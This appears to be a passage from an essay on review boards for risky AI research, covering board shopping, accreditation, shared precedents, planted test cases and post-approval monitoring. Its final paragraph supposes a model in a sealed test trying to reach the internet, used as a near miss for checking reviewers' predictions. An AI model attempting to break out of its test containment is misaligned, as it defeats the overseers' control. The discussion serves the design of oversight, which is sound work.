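If researchers can choose their board, some will choose an easy one. Suppose each board has a 20% chance of approving a dangerous project. A researcher who can try three boards has a 49% chance of approval, and one who can try five has a 67% chance. Allen worries that pressure to publish and financial interests could create a market for boards that underestimate risk. In the GAO's test with an invented device, one private board approved a study that two others had criticised.

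IFP nevertheless argues for letting researchers choose among accredited boards. Competition could shorten delays, and researchers could go elsewhere if their local board was obstructive. The two concerns are compatible if boards compete on speed and service but not on how much risk they accept. Every board would use the same limit, take the same planted tests and see any earlier refusal of the project. An accrediting body could suspend boards that repeatedly missed serious faults. That body would have to set the tests, because boards could make their own tests easy.

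Inside a company, staff should assign the panel, and the team that proposes a project should have no say in who reviews it. The company as a whole could still be lenient, and duplicate reviews would reveal that only if some of the second panels came from outside the company.

### Uniform mistakes

Sharing a form, limit and file could lead every panel to make the same mistake. Coleman acknowledges that reasoning from past cases carries this danger, since a faulty early decision may shape later ones. But he argues that comparing cases can also expose errors, because a principle that seemed sensible in one case may produce an absurd result in another.

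Panels can depart from the file of precedents if they explain why, and the form should end with a blank space for harms its designers did not foresee. Organisations could give each precedent an expiry date, perhaps a year for any that depends on what models can do. At least one panel member should come from outside the field, because people who work on the same models tend to share assumptions about them. Planted cases are less useful for finding unforeseen harms, since staff can only plant faults they already know about.

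The remaining check is to compare the panels' estimates with what later happens. At a meeting that HHS summarised, experts discussed four ways to measure how well IRBs work: monitoring studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of the board's deliberations. Monitoring after approval is the easiest to adapt to AI research. Staff could check whether a team kept its promises and whether anything unexpected happened.

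Serious accidents would be too rare to show whether the estimates were right. If 50 projects a year each carried a risk of 0.1%, the organisation would expect one accident in twenty years. Even if the true risk were three times as high, five years could easily pass without an accident. Near misses are more common and can also be used to check reviewers' predictions. For example, if a model in a sealed test tries to reach the internet and fails, the panel can check whether any reviewer predicted the attempt.
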